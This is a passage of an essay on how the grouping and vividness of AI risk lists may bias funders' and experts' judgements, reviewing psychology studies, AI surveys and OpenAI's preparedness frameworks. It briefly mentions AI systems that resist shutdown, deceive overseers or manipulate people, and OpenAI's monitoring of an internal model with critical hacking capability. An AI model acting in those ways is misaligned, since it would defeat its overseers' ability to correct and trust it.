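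In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death had natural causes at 58% on average. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three figures added up to 73%. The true figure was about 92%, so splitting the category made the total more accurate. Splitting unnatural causes made the total less accurate, raising it from 32% to 53% when the true figure was about 8%. A more detailed list raises people's estimates, which makes them more accurate only if they were too low.

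Adding detail can also lower probability estimates. The psychologist Edward Wisniewski and his co-authors found that people judged an event less likely when its description named an atypical example than when it named none. Support theory in its original form doesn't predict this result. A list that illustrated AI misuse with an obscure kind of fraud might therefore make misuse seem less likely.

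Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, offered a simpler mechanism. They suggest that people start by giving every listed option the same probability, which is called an ignorance prior, and then adjust too little towards what they believe. A simple way to write this is

estimate = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × belief

where *n* is the number of options and *w* is the pull of the equal split. If someone believes an option has a 5% chance and *w* is 0.3, they will say about 7% when the list has eight options and 13.5% when it has three.

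Across five studies, Fox and Clemen found that people's estimates leaned towards splitting probability equally among the listed options, for both separate events and continuous quantities. They argue that memory, ambiguous labels and deference to the list's author can't fully explain this. The bias was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but even leading specialists in decision analysis showed it. That is worrying for AI risk, where experts disagree most about the risks with no historical record.

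*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that when people gave a range instead of a single figure, both ends of the range still shifted depending on how the possibilities were grouped. The ranges that experts supply for models of AI risk could therefore be biased by how the risks are grouped.

### Smaller effects in a larger sample

The early experiments used small groups, and many psychology findings from that period have shrunk or vanished when researchers repeated the experiments. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) recruited 603 Americans to repeat four studies from a 2003 paper by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich. Ding and Feldman published their plan before collecting the data.

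These studies changed the wording of a question but kept the event the same. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, which gives an ignorance prior of 50%. "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven possibilities and a prior of 14%. The table gives people's average estimates, with the prior that each wording suggests in brackets.

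| Question | Yes-or-no wording | Wording that suggests several outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest day of the week | 31.9% (50%) | 26.7% (14%) |
| Sports result | 27.7% (50%) | 25.1% (14%) |
| Best-performing share of 30 | 19.8% (50%) | 18.0% (3%) |
| Weather event covering five days of seven | 56.8% (50%) | 66.9% (71%) |
| Job offer, after reading part of a reference | 59.9% (50%) | 47.5% (10%) |

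All five averages moved in the predicted direction, but the difference for shares was too small to distinguish from chance, and the difference for sports was statistically significant in only some of the tests. Ding and Feldman made 11 comparisons with the original effects. The new effect was about as large as the original in one comparison, smaller in seven and not found in three.

The job offer question is the most similar of these questions to a judgement about AI risk, because people had some relevant evidence but still had to interpret it. It also produced one of the largest effects, a gap of 12 percentage points.

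The null result most relevant to priorities came from a test of whether wording changes people's choices. In the original paper, people could take a small payment for certain or bet on which company's shares would rise most, and more of them took the bet when the wording suggested a fifty-fifty chance. In the 2025 version, they could take $10 for certain or get $50 if IBM did best of the 30 companies. With the yes-or-no wording, 21% took the bet, compared with 24% with the other wording. Estimates can evidently shift without changing what people do, although this was a single choice about shares, and the wording had no clear effect on estimates about shares either.

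### Dividing money between groups

The evidence for partition dependence is stronger when people divide up a budget. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005), people divided hypothetical donations between one international charity fund and four local ones. The international fund got 21% on average when all five funds were presented as separate options, and 55% when the four local funds were presented as subdivisions of a single "local" option. An equal split among the options shown would have given it 20% and 50%, so most people probably stayed close to an equal split.

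In the same paper, graduate students said how a university should divide financial aid among families with different incomes. Some saw five brackets at or below $75,000 a year and one above it, while others saw one at or below $75,000 and five above. Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, repeated the experiment with 121 people at Wesleyan University in Connecticut.

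| Brackets shown | Share for families at or below $75,000, original | Share in the 2020 replication | Share under an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at or below $75,000, one above | 95.9% | 94.7% | 83.3% |
| One at or below $75,000, five above | 47.7% | 49.4% | 16.7% |

In both conditions, people gave poorer families much more than an equal split would have, so they clearly had views of their own. But those families got almost all the money under one arrangement of the brackets and about half of it under the other.

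The effect was still clear when people could see that the brackets were arbitrary. In a second experiment by Xing and colleagues, 98 people saw both sets of brackets and assigned themselves to one using the last digit of their student number. This dealt with the objection that someone who sees five brackets above $75,000 might reasonably infer that many applicants are that well off.

Wesleyan was also a hard place to find the effect, because a change to its admissions policy had led to protests and made financial aid a familiar subject of debate. The 71 participants in the first experiment who received financial aid themselves gave somewhat more to poorer families, but the researchers found no sign that the brackets influenced them less.

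Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated three of Fox and colleagues' experiments with 607 people online. The grouping effect appeared in all three, but it was smaller than the original in the two with comparable figures. It fell from 3.5 to 2.1 standard deviations in one, which is still very large, and from 1.3 to 0.4 in the other.

The clearest failure to replicate is the candy bowl study. Fox and colleagues had reported that people choosing from several bowls of sweets spread their choices across the bowls, so the arrangement affected what they took. In *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments with 300 people, including one very close to the original, and found that the bowls didn't reliably change people's choices. They didn't question partition dependence in general. People usually know which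 sweets they like, but few have a firm opinion on what percentage of a budget a given income bracket should get. Dividing safety funding between categories of AI risk is more like dividing that budget.

### Are experts immune?

Fox and colleagues found weaker grouping effects among people with more experience of the options or stronger preferences, which would be reassuring if it held for grant-makers. But when Li repeated the experiment on experience, Li found the grouping effect again and did not find that experience weakened it.

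Grouping appears to affect professionals' choices too. Xing and colleagues describe an experiment in which primary care providers read about a patient and chose a treatment. They were less likely to pick one of the more aggressive options when the form grouped those options together than when it listed each one separately. Ding and Feldman cite a 2020 study of hiring in which experienced human resources professionals, like other people, chose candidates who varied more in whichever characteristic the list was grouped by, such as nationality or university. Both studies tested trained people on the kind of decision they make at work, though neither involved AI.

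Companies seem to behave similarly with their own money. *Corporate Capital Allocation* (Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo, 2011) examined the investments of American firms with several businesses and found that spending leaned towards an equal split across the units. Company records alone can't establish that the grouping caused this, because managers may share money evenly to avoid conflict between divisions. The researchers therefore also ran experiments in which experienced managers had no divisions to placate. The way a company was divided into units still affected their allocations.

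When people rate the importance of a decision's objectives, they also tend to give more weight to an objective that is split into several parts. A panel that scored AI projects on "security", "fairness" and "safety" could change the result just by replacing "safety" with three narrower criteria.

### Regrouping the *International AI Safety Report*

The first section split a budget equally in two ways based on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and malicious use got either a third or half of it. The table shows the share each entry gets when one funder splits the money equally over all eight entries and another splits it equally over the three categories, then equally within each.

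| Entry | Equal split over entries | Equal split over categories, then within each |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal uses of AI-generated content | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Influence and manipulation | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Biological and chemical risks | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Unreliability | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Loss of control | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Labour market | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Human autonomy | 12.5% | 16.7% |

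If each funder had $120 million to spend, the first would give $15 million each to loss of control and cyberattacks, while the second would give $20 million to loss of control and $10 million to cyberattacks.

Real funders have opinions, so a fairer example lets them compromise between their own view and an equal split. Suppose both would ideally give loss of control 20% and cyberattacks 15%, and each settles halfway. The first would give loss of control about 16% and cyberattacks about 14%, while the second would give them about 18% and 12%. A committee might not notice differences this small, but each is worth more than $2 million a year in this budget.

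Whether grouping raises or lowers a risk's weight depends on the list. The MIT AI Risk Repository puts AI systems that pursue conflicting goals in a category with five other entries, while privacy shares its category with only one. Splitting the weight equally over all 24 entries would give each 4.2%. Splitting it equally over the seven categories first, and then within each category, would give conflicting goals 2.4% and privacy 7.1%. Grouping would therefore give loss of control more weight in one document and a very similar risk less weight in another.

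Short lists differ even more in how much weight they give the same risk. Two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, so dividing effort equally among the thresholds would give these weapons half of it. The European code groups them with nuclear and radiological weapons in a single entry, which would get a quarter of the effort under an equal split.

No organisation is known to divide its money this way, and probably few come close. Grant-makers mostly choose between applications, and an excellent project on cyberattacks may win funding whatever heading it falls under. The effect is more plausible earlier, when someone decides how many programmes to set up and how much to give each. The headings of a well-known report are a convenient template for those decisions, and few people can say what the right percentages would be.

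Splitting money equally among the listed risks can be reasonable. If nobody knows which of eight dangers is the worst, an equal split limits the damage from guessing wrong. The grouping can also carry information, since a report may list four kinds of malicious use because four distinct problems are known. But a funder who relies on this has to assume that the headings are meant to show where money should go, when most are meant to make the document easy to read.

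### Question wording in surveys about AI

Surveys of extinction risk provide the closest evidence on AI itself. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues spent late 2023 surveying 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They randomly assigned respondents different versions of the question about extinction.

| What the researchers gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
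|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same outcome because humans can't control advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

The last version is narrower than the first, because it leaves out disasters that people cause by deliberately misusing AI systems they fully control. It therefore can't be more likely, yet its median estimate was twice as high. One explanation, from support theory, is that naming a specific way for the disaster to happen brings more evidence to mind.

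The difference in medians probably exaggerates the effect. People tend to give round answers such as 5% and 10%, so a small change of opinion can move the median from one to the other. The means differ by only about three points. But chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the medians for the same two questions were also 5% and 10% in the previous survey, in 2022.

Wording had a larger effect on the researchers' timelines. Those asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Those asked when every occupation could be fully automated gave a 50% chance by 2116. The second group had first thought about particular jobs, which may have brought obstacles to mind. AI has advanced so much since 2023 that neither date is a useful forecast now, but the 69-year gap still shows how much an answer can depend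 on the question.

The public's answers can change much more. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys that asked American college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent said 2%. Others saw examples of very unlikely events and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 30 million, roughly 600,000 times lower.

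That comparison changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. Percentages make very small chances awkward to express, and few people think to write 0.0001%. But a list of rare accidents also encourages people to place extinction among them. Either way, most respondents can't have had a settled opinion for the survey to measure. An official who cites "what the public thinks" about AI extinction should first check how the question was worded.

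The response format may also have affected the Delphi survey, in which experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. An expert with no idea what to expect would give each level 20 points, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. For the five top-ranked risks, the estimates of that chance were between 12.8% and 21.5%. If an expert believes a catastrophe has a 1% chance, and the pull toward an equal split is again 0.3, they would answer 6.7%. On a scale with ten levels, only one of them catastrophic, they would answer 3.7%.

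This is an inference from Fox and Clemen's work, and the experts may have meant what they said. Specialists don't always spread probability evenly across the options they are given. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of human-level AI, the median share for "extremely bad" was 5%, far below the 20% that an even split would give. The Delphi survey also used the same scale for every risk, so any effect of the scale should have changed the levels of the estimates more than the order of the risks. But it would also have moved the estimates for all 24 risks closer together, and one of the survey's main results was that no risks clearly stood out.

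### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment has shown funders or officials the same AI risks in different groupings and compared the budgets or priorities they chose. The experiments on grouping were about topics other than AI. The surveys on AI varied the question rather than the list of risks, and none of these studies tracked spending.

Researchers could run the missing experiment at little cost. They could take the eight entries of the *International AI Safety Report*, show one group of participants a flat list and another the same entries in their three categories, and ask everyone to divide a safety budget. A third group could see loss of control split into two entries, such as systems that resist shutdown and systems that deceive their overseers. This would test whether splitting a risk increases its share of the budget, as splitting a branch of the fault tree increased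 the importance people gave it.

By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about 16/*d*² people per group to detect an expected difference of *d* standard deviations. An effect of 0.43, the smaller of the two that Li measured, would take 87 people per group. An effect of 0.25, like the one Ding and Feldman found for the hottest day of the week, would take 256. A study that divided a panel as large as the Delphi survey's in two could detect an effect of 0.43 but would probably miss one of 0.25.

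An organisation that has to set priorities now can run a rough test with its own staff by asking half of them to divide the budget under one set of headings and half under another, then comparing the totals for each risk. If loss of control gets about the same share both times, the headings probably aren't having much effect on the decision. If its share differs by a third, the staff should discuss what they believe about the risk before anyone approves the budget.

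## Do vivid stories draw more attention than they should?

Vivid stories may draw too much attention because they are easy to remember. Readers are likely to remember the supervisor in the blackout story long after they have forgotten a catalogue entry about insecure code. The wording of a question or the headings over a budget can also shift people's judgements, but those effects don't depend on anything being memorable.

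Critics of vivid stories make three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that detail makes an event seem more likely, that vivid material persuades people more than dry material does, and that attention to a dramatic risk takes attention away from other risks. Most of the evidence comes from studies of floods, crime, health and advertising, and the largest experiments on AI test only the claim about attention.

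### Does detail make an event seem more likely?

A blackout caused by faulty AI-written code can't be more likely than a blackout from any cause, because the second description covers every case of the first. In general,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Breaking this rule is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether forecasters make this mistake. In 1982 they asked 245 Canadian students, and then 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, how likely various events were in the following year. Most of the people in Istanbul were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. Each person saw either an outcome alone or the same outcome together with a possible cause. The table gives the geometric means of their estimates.

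| Group | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
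| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

The professionals thought the invasion and the diplomatic break together were more than three times as likely as the break alone. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people first judge how likely the outcome would be if the cause happened, which is an easier question. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion a 1% chance and thinks it would lead to a break 30% of the time. The chance of both is 0.3%, but the 30% comes to mind first and raises the forecaster's estimate. The effect was smaller for oil, probably because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption thinks of high prices anyway.

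Another of their experiments shows how much the causal link matters. In it, 58% of students judged "this man has had a heart attack and is over 55" more probable than "this man has had a heart attack". Only 29% made the equivalent mistake when the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men.

A suggested cause raises estimates most when it is plausible, fairly likely in itself and unlikely to have occurred to people unprompted. Scenario writers look for causes like that, such as the halved review team in the blackout story.

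Stories also suit some kinds of disaster better than others. A plan with five steps, each 80% likely to succeed, works about 33% of the time. A disaster that can happen in any of 40 independent ways, each with a 1% chance, is about equally likely. But it is easier to write a readable story about the five steps than about 40 unlikely accidents. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probability using scenarios will therefore think the plan is more likely. In the case of AI, people could give too much weight to a system taking over step by step, and too little to a complicated network failing for one of many small reasons.

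### Which estimate is wrong?

The forecasters' inconsistent answers don't show that the story misled anyone. The story about Poland described a route to a diplomatic break that the forecasters who didn't read it may have overlooked. A reader commenting on *Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that when people rate a detailed event as more likely than the bare event, the first estimate may be too high or the second too low. If the right estimate for the break was 1%, the story brought the forecasters who read it closer to the truth.

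The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that the error largely disappears when a question asks for the number of cases out of 100 rather than for a probability. *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* argues that his wider programme has merit but his attack on the original findings goes too far. Tversky and Kahneman found that explanation can help. In a bet on rolls of a die, most students preferred a longer sequence to a shorter one contained within it. When another 88 students saw the arguments for both choices written out, 76% picked the correct argument. A similar explanation was much less effective for a question about a woman's personality, so a warning at the top of a scenario may not protect readers from the fallacy.

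The error can also affect what people would pay for protection. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, found that consumers made hypothetical insurance choices that broke basic laws of probability. In the best-known example, people would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism alone than for flight insurance against any cause, including terrorism. Johnson and colleagues think the same thing happens in real insurance markets, but they support this with illustrations, not an experiment. If funders behave like these consumers, they might pay more for a defence against one vividly described AI attack than for a general defence that would stop that attack and several others.

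### Experts who explore many futures

Planners often write several scenarios to avoid being swayed too much by one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this practice by having specialists in world politics work through scenarios on questions such as whether Canada would break up. Afterward, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%.

In an invented example, an expert first gives Canada a 70% chance of staying together and a 30% chance of splitting. The expert then imagines three ways it could split, finds each fairly believable and gives each 20%, which brings the total to 130%. Scaling the figures down to total 100% makes them consistent, but the chance of a split is now 46%, up from 30%, even though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada. Support theory predicts this kind of inflation.

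The economist Bryan Caplan, writing about the research on Econlib (2006), stresses that the exercise led experts to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Those most prone to this were specialists in the topic who were also "foxes", Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas and are willing to revise them. "Hedgehogs", who interpret everything through one big theory, avoided the error because they dismissed the strange scenarios. Caplan concludes that consultants who sell scenarios as a cure for overconfidence are overconfident about that method.

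People who dismiss alternatives, however, could easily miss a new kind of AI risk. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2017) found that experts with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. A research director who has to judge unfamiliar dangers needs to be open to alternatives without giving vivid ones too much weight.

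Arithmetic may provide part of that protection. In a large forecasting tournament, Tetlock and his colleagues trained some participants in developing scenarios and others in reasoning about probability, for less than an hour a year. According to *Better forecasting*, the scenario training included the rule that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. The same source says there is limited evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions, and describes the training as a rare exception. Tetlock later argued for combining the two approaches. *A Better Crystal Ball*, Good Judgment's summary of that proposal, says the combination would give policymakers both a range of possible futures and regular updates on which one is becoming more likely. Good Judgment sells forecasts and training, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

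### Does vivid material persuade people more?

A story could make readers care more about a risk without changing how likely they think it is. But the usual argument that vivid stories draw too much attention starts from availability, the tendency to judge an event as common if examples come to mind easily. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, estimated how many people die from each of 41 causes. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, which actually killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide was about as common as death from stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people. In general, they overestimated deaths from dramatic causes and underestimated deaths from causes that kill one person at a time.

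Two American newspapers showed the same bias in their reporting. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides did, yet the papers printed about three times as many articles about homicides. After allowing for how common each cause of death was, the correlation between people's estimates and the deaths reported was 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. Press coverage may shape people's estimates, but Slovic and colleagues point out that editors may also print what readers already consider important.

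Thinking of more examples of a danger doesn't always make it more convincing. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (2017) reviews 142 papers on a standard experiment in which people list either a few or many examples of something before judging it. The hypothesis is that they judge by how easy the task felt, not by how many examples they produced. An official who struggles to think of a twelfth way for AI to cause a blackout might therefore find the danger less convincing than one who had to think of only three.

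The link between being memorable and being persuasive is weaker than it seems. In 1982 Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed laboratory studies of vividness and concluded that its effect was "weak if existent at all". Later experiments by Taylor, Thompson and others found a possible reason why so many people believe in the effect. People thought vivid messages were persuasive, but those messages changed their own attitudes no more than plain ones did.

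Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, were able to combine 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. In these experiments, one group saw a vivid message, with a photograph or a personal testimony for instance, and another saw a plain one. The difference between the groups, in standard deviations, was:

| Outcome | All studies | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
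| Attitude | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Intention to act | 0.39 | 0.22 |

With a difference of 0.31, the average person who saw the vivid message was more favourable than about 62% of those who saw the plain one. With a difference of 0.17, the figure is about 57%, and with no effect it would be 50%. Taylor and Thompson were therefore slightly too pessimistic.

Results varied widely between studies, and in some the vivid message did worse. One suggested explanation is that striking material distracts people from the argument. Blondé and Girandola found that vividness changed attitudes less when the topic was negative, which counts against using disaster stories as warnings. But testimonies affected intentions more than other kinds of vivid material did, and a scenario told through a single control room is closer to a testimony than to an abstract warning. Many of the participants were students, and the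 researchers measured attitudes and intentions, not what people did afterwards.

*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 61 papers that compared anecdotes with statistics. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for example because a threat was severe, concerned health or affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when engagement was low.

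It isn't obvious which of these fits AI catastrophe, because extinction is as severe as a threat can be but feels remote to many people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that the remoteness matters more. It says that warnings of extinction have failed to produce sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see themselves in the story. It also says that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and report that the results support this view. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, so they were looking for messages that raise concern, whereas a funder wants to know whether a message raises more concern than the evidence justifies.

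In the 1970s, biologists publicly raised the remote possibility that new organisms created in recombinant DNA research could escape from laboratories. At first people praised their sense of responsibility. Then the scarier versions of the scenario got the most publicity, people often forgot during the debate that the dangers were hypothetical, and some of the scientists who had spoken up were attacked. Slovic and colleagues conclude that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more dangerous, whatever the evidence about it.

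### Do stories of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk from AI had by then come up in the White House and 10 Downing Street. Critics feared that discussion of this risk would crowd out problems such as biased decisions and disinformation.

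Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 members of the public: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

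The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause one rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If this worry displaced others, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The next table shows how those ratings changed. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

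| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

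Only one of the six results points towards distraction. After adjustment for multiple testing, it narrowly misses the 0.05 cut-off, and it did not reappear in the later, larger study. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of 69 unadjusted tests would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. In the third study, people in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

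This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people care less about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effects of longer exposure, or of a book-length scenario such as *AI 2027*, which readers may think about for weeks. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could give two risks the same high score, whereas a safety team has to divide its time between them. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in the first two studies to rank impacts, but they based their conclusion on the separate ratings.

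*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as humanlike, treats the experiments as evidence against individuals being distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

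The argument that talk of existential risk distracts institutions from present harms also has gaps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the argument step by step. One version holds that such talk increases hype and investment in AI, which distracts from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused more concern about existential risk. Even if the talk did attract investment, someone would still have to show that the investment made present harms harder to address. The paper gives more credit to the complaint that technology executives can distract from those harms when they oppose regulation and recommend self-regulation, but it questions whether existential risk made those executives prominent.

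A topic's share of attention can fall while the amount it receives grows. Suppose funders spend $100 million a year on AI risks, $60 million of it on present harms. A frightening scenario then attracts new money that raises the total to $150 million, and the share for present harms drops from 60% to 45%. Those projects now receive $67.5 million, which is $7.5 million more than before. If the total had stayed at $100 million, the same drop in share would have cost them $15 million. To show that vivid stories distract from other risks, researchers therefore need to measure total spending as well as shares.

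None of these experiments tested people who decide which AI safety research to fund. The effect of detail on probability judgments is the most likely to apply to them, since it appeared in professional forecasters and in specialists on world politics. Most of the evidence on persuasion comes from students and consumers, and a grant-maker who spends weeks comparing proposals may react differently. The public's results on competition between risks are a poor guide to grant-makers, because only grant-makers have a fixed budget to divide.

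### Risks that make poor stories

The opposite worry is that slow, undramatic risks get too little attention because they are hard to turn into good stories. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the wonderful stories in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but don't show where the greatest risk lies. *WHO and artificial intelligence* distinguishes "strong" narratives, about superintelligence or AI that transforms everything, from "weak" ones, about particular applications. It reports that both appear in policy documents, while academic and public debate mostly repeats the strong ones.

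The studies of causes of death suggest that people could underestimate the other risks. People underestimated deaths from unspectacular causes such as diabetes and emphysema, which killed many people but rarely made the news. The gradual loss of manual skills among grid operators is also unspectacular, and it could do serious harm while getting little news coverage.

Such neglect would matter even to someone who cares only about catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI systems can also make other existential risks worse. It proposes mechanisms but doesn't estimate how large their effects are, so it gives a reason to study the undramatic harms without showing how much funding that research should get.

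Scenario writers can reply that vivid stories help people imagine risks they would otherwise miss. Slovic and colleagues cite 1962 research which found that people living on flood plains treated the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen, and had trouble picturing one that had never occurred. Nobody has lived through a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, so on this view a detailed story makes up for some of the missing experience. Tversky and Kahneman agree that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but object to using them as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

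Vivid stories are defensible when they describe a risk that people underrate. But a good writer can make an overrated risk just as vivid, as the scare over recombinant DNA showed. Readers can't tell from the quality of a story whether the risk is underrated or overrated, so they need other evidence, such as test results, incident reports or forecasts from people with a good record.

More stories about slow risks might restore some balance, but gradual harm is hard to make into a story. Even in Kasirzadeh's story of accumulating harms, a sudden attack sets off the collapse.

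## Do risk lists change what safety work is done?

Grouping items differently can change how people divide a hypothetical budget, and vivid detail can change their estimates. Neither result shows that real organisations hire, test or spend differently because of a list.

One view is that listing a risk leads to safety work on it. Once a company or government lists a risk, someone has to take responsibility for it, and that person soon asks for a test, a team and a budget. The opposing view is that people choose what to work on based on money, law, incidents, commercial interest and ease of measurement, and the list only records those choices.

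The drafting of the European code gives some support to both views. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension over whether "systemic risk" should mean mainly extreme dangers or give other kinds of risk equal weight. The four risks in the final version are largely traditional concerns of AI safety, and they hardly cover fundamental rights. This fits the second view, which predicts that a negotiated list records who prevailed. But the negotiators probably wouldn't have argued over the list if they had expected it to have no effect.

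If risk lists change what safety work is done, work on a risk should grow after someone lists it and shrink after someone removes it, with no other change to explain the difference. If lists follow the work, the work should come first, or both should change soon after an accident, a new law or a useful new test. Timing alone can't show which explanation is right, because people can anticipate a list. A company that expects a law to name a risk may start work a year early, and the work would then precede the list that caused it.

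### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each was rated on a scale from "low" to "critical". In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion, which didn't meet its new criteria. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

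If safety work follows risk lists, tests of persuasion should have disappeared from OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The evidence suggests that they have. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives capability levels for the three remaining tracked categories. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has sections on harmful requests, jailbreaks, health and factual errors, but none of these describes a test of how well the model persuades people.

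But OpenAI also tests for risks outside its tracked categories. The Astra card reports results on emotional reliance, self-harm and eating disorders, with separate tests for users under 18. Many of the test cases come from real conversations that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI seems to have chosen these tests in response to problems its product was causing, which fits the second view better.

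Manipulation then returned to an OpenAI list because of the law, but its inclusion has so far led to little testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian requirements, names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The framework has no capability tiers for manipulation but has three for each of the other risks, although most of those for loss of control are still exploratory. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than tests before release.

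OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its risk list is also weaker evidence than it looks that such lists change safety work. OpenAI announced the new list and its new way of handling persuasion together. If its staff had already decided that testing for persuasion before release was not worth the effort, the new list only recorded that decision.

Google DeepMind studied how generative AI manipulates people before it listed harmful manipulation as a risk. When it added the risk to its framework in September 2025, it said the entry built on that research (Google DeepMind, 2025). The two companies also disagreed about whether this risk was ready for a threshold, so "ease of measurement" depends partly on how much work a company has already put into measuring.

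### A threshold and an incident

The strongest recent support for the first view comes from hacking, a risk OpenAI has tracked since 2023. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. For 16 months, its framework had required safeguards for models at this level during development as well as before release.

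With the rule already in place, OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, restricted access to them, and monitored all internal use of the model with tools. It also required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and paused any work that did not comply.

OpenAI first tightened its controls on training and testing after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, which centred on difficult problems from a hacking test named ExploitGym. It then decided, "soon after", that Astra might be Critical.

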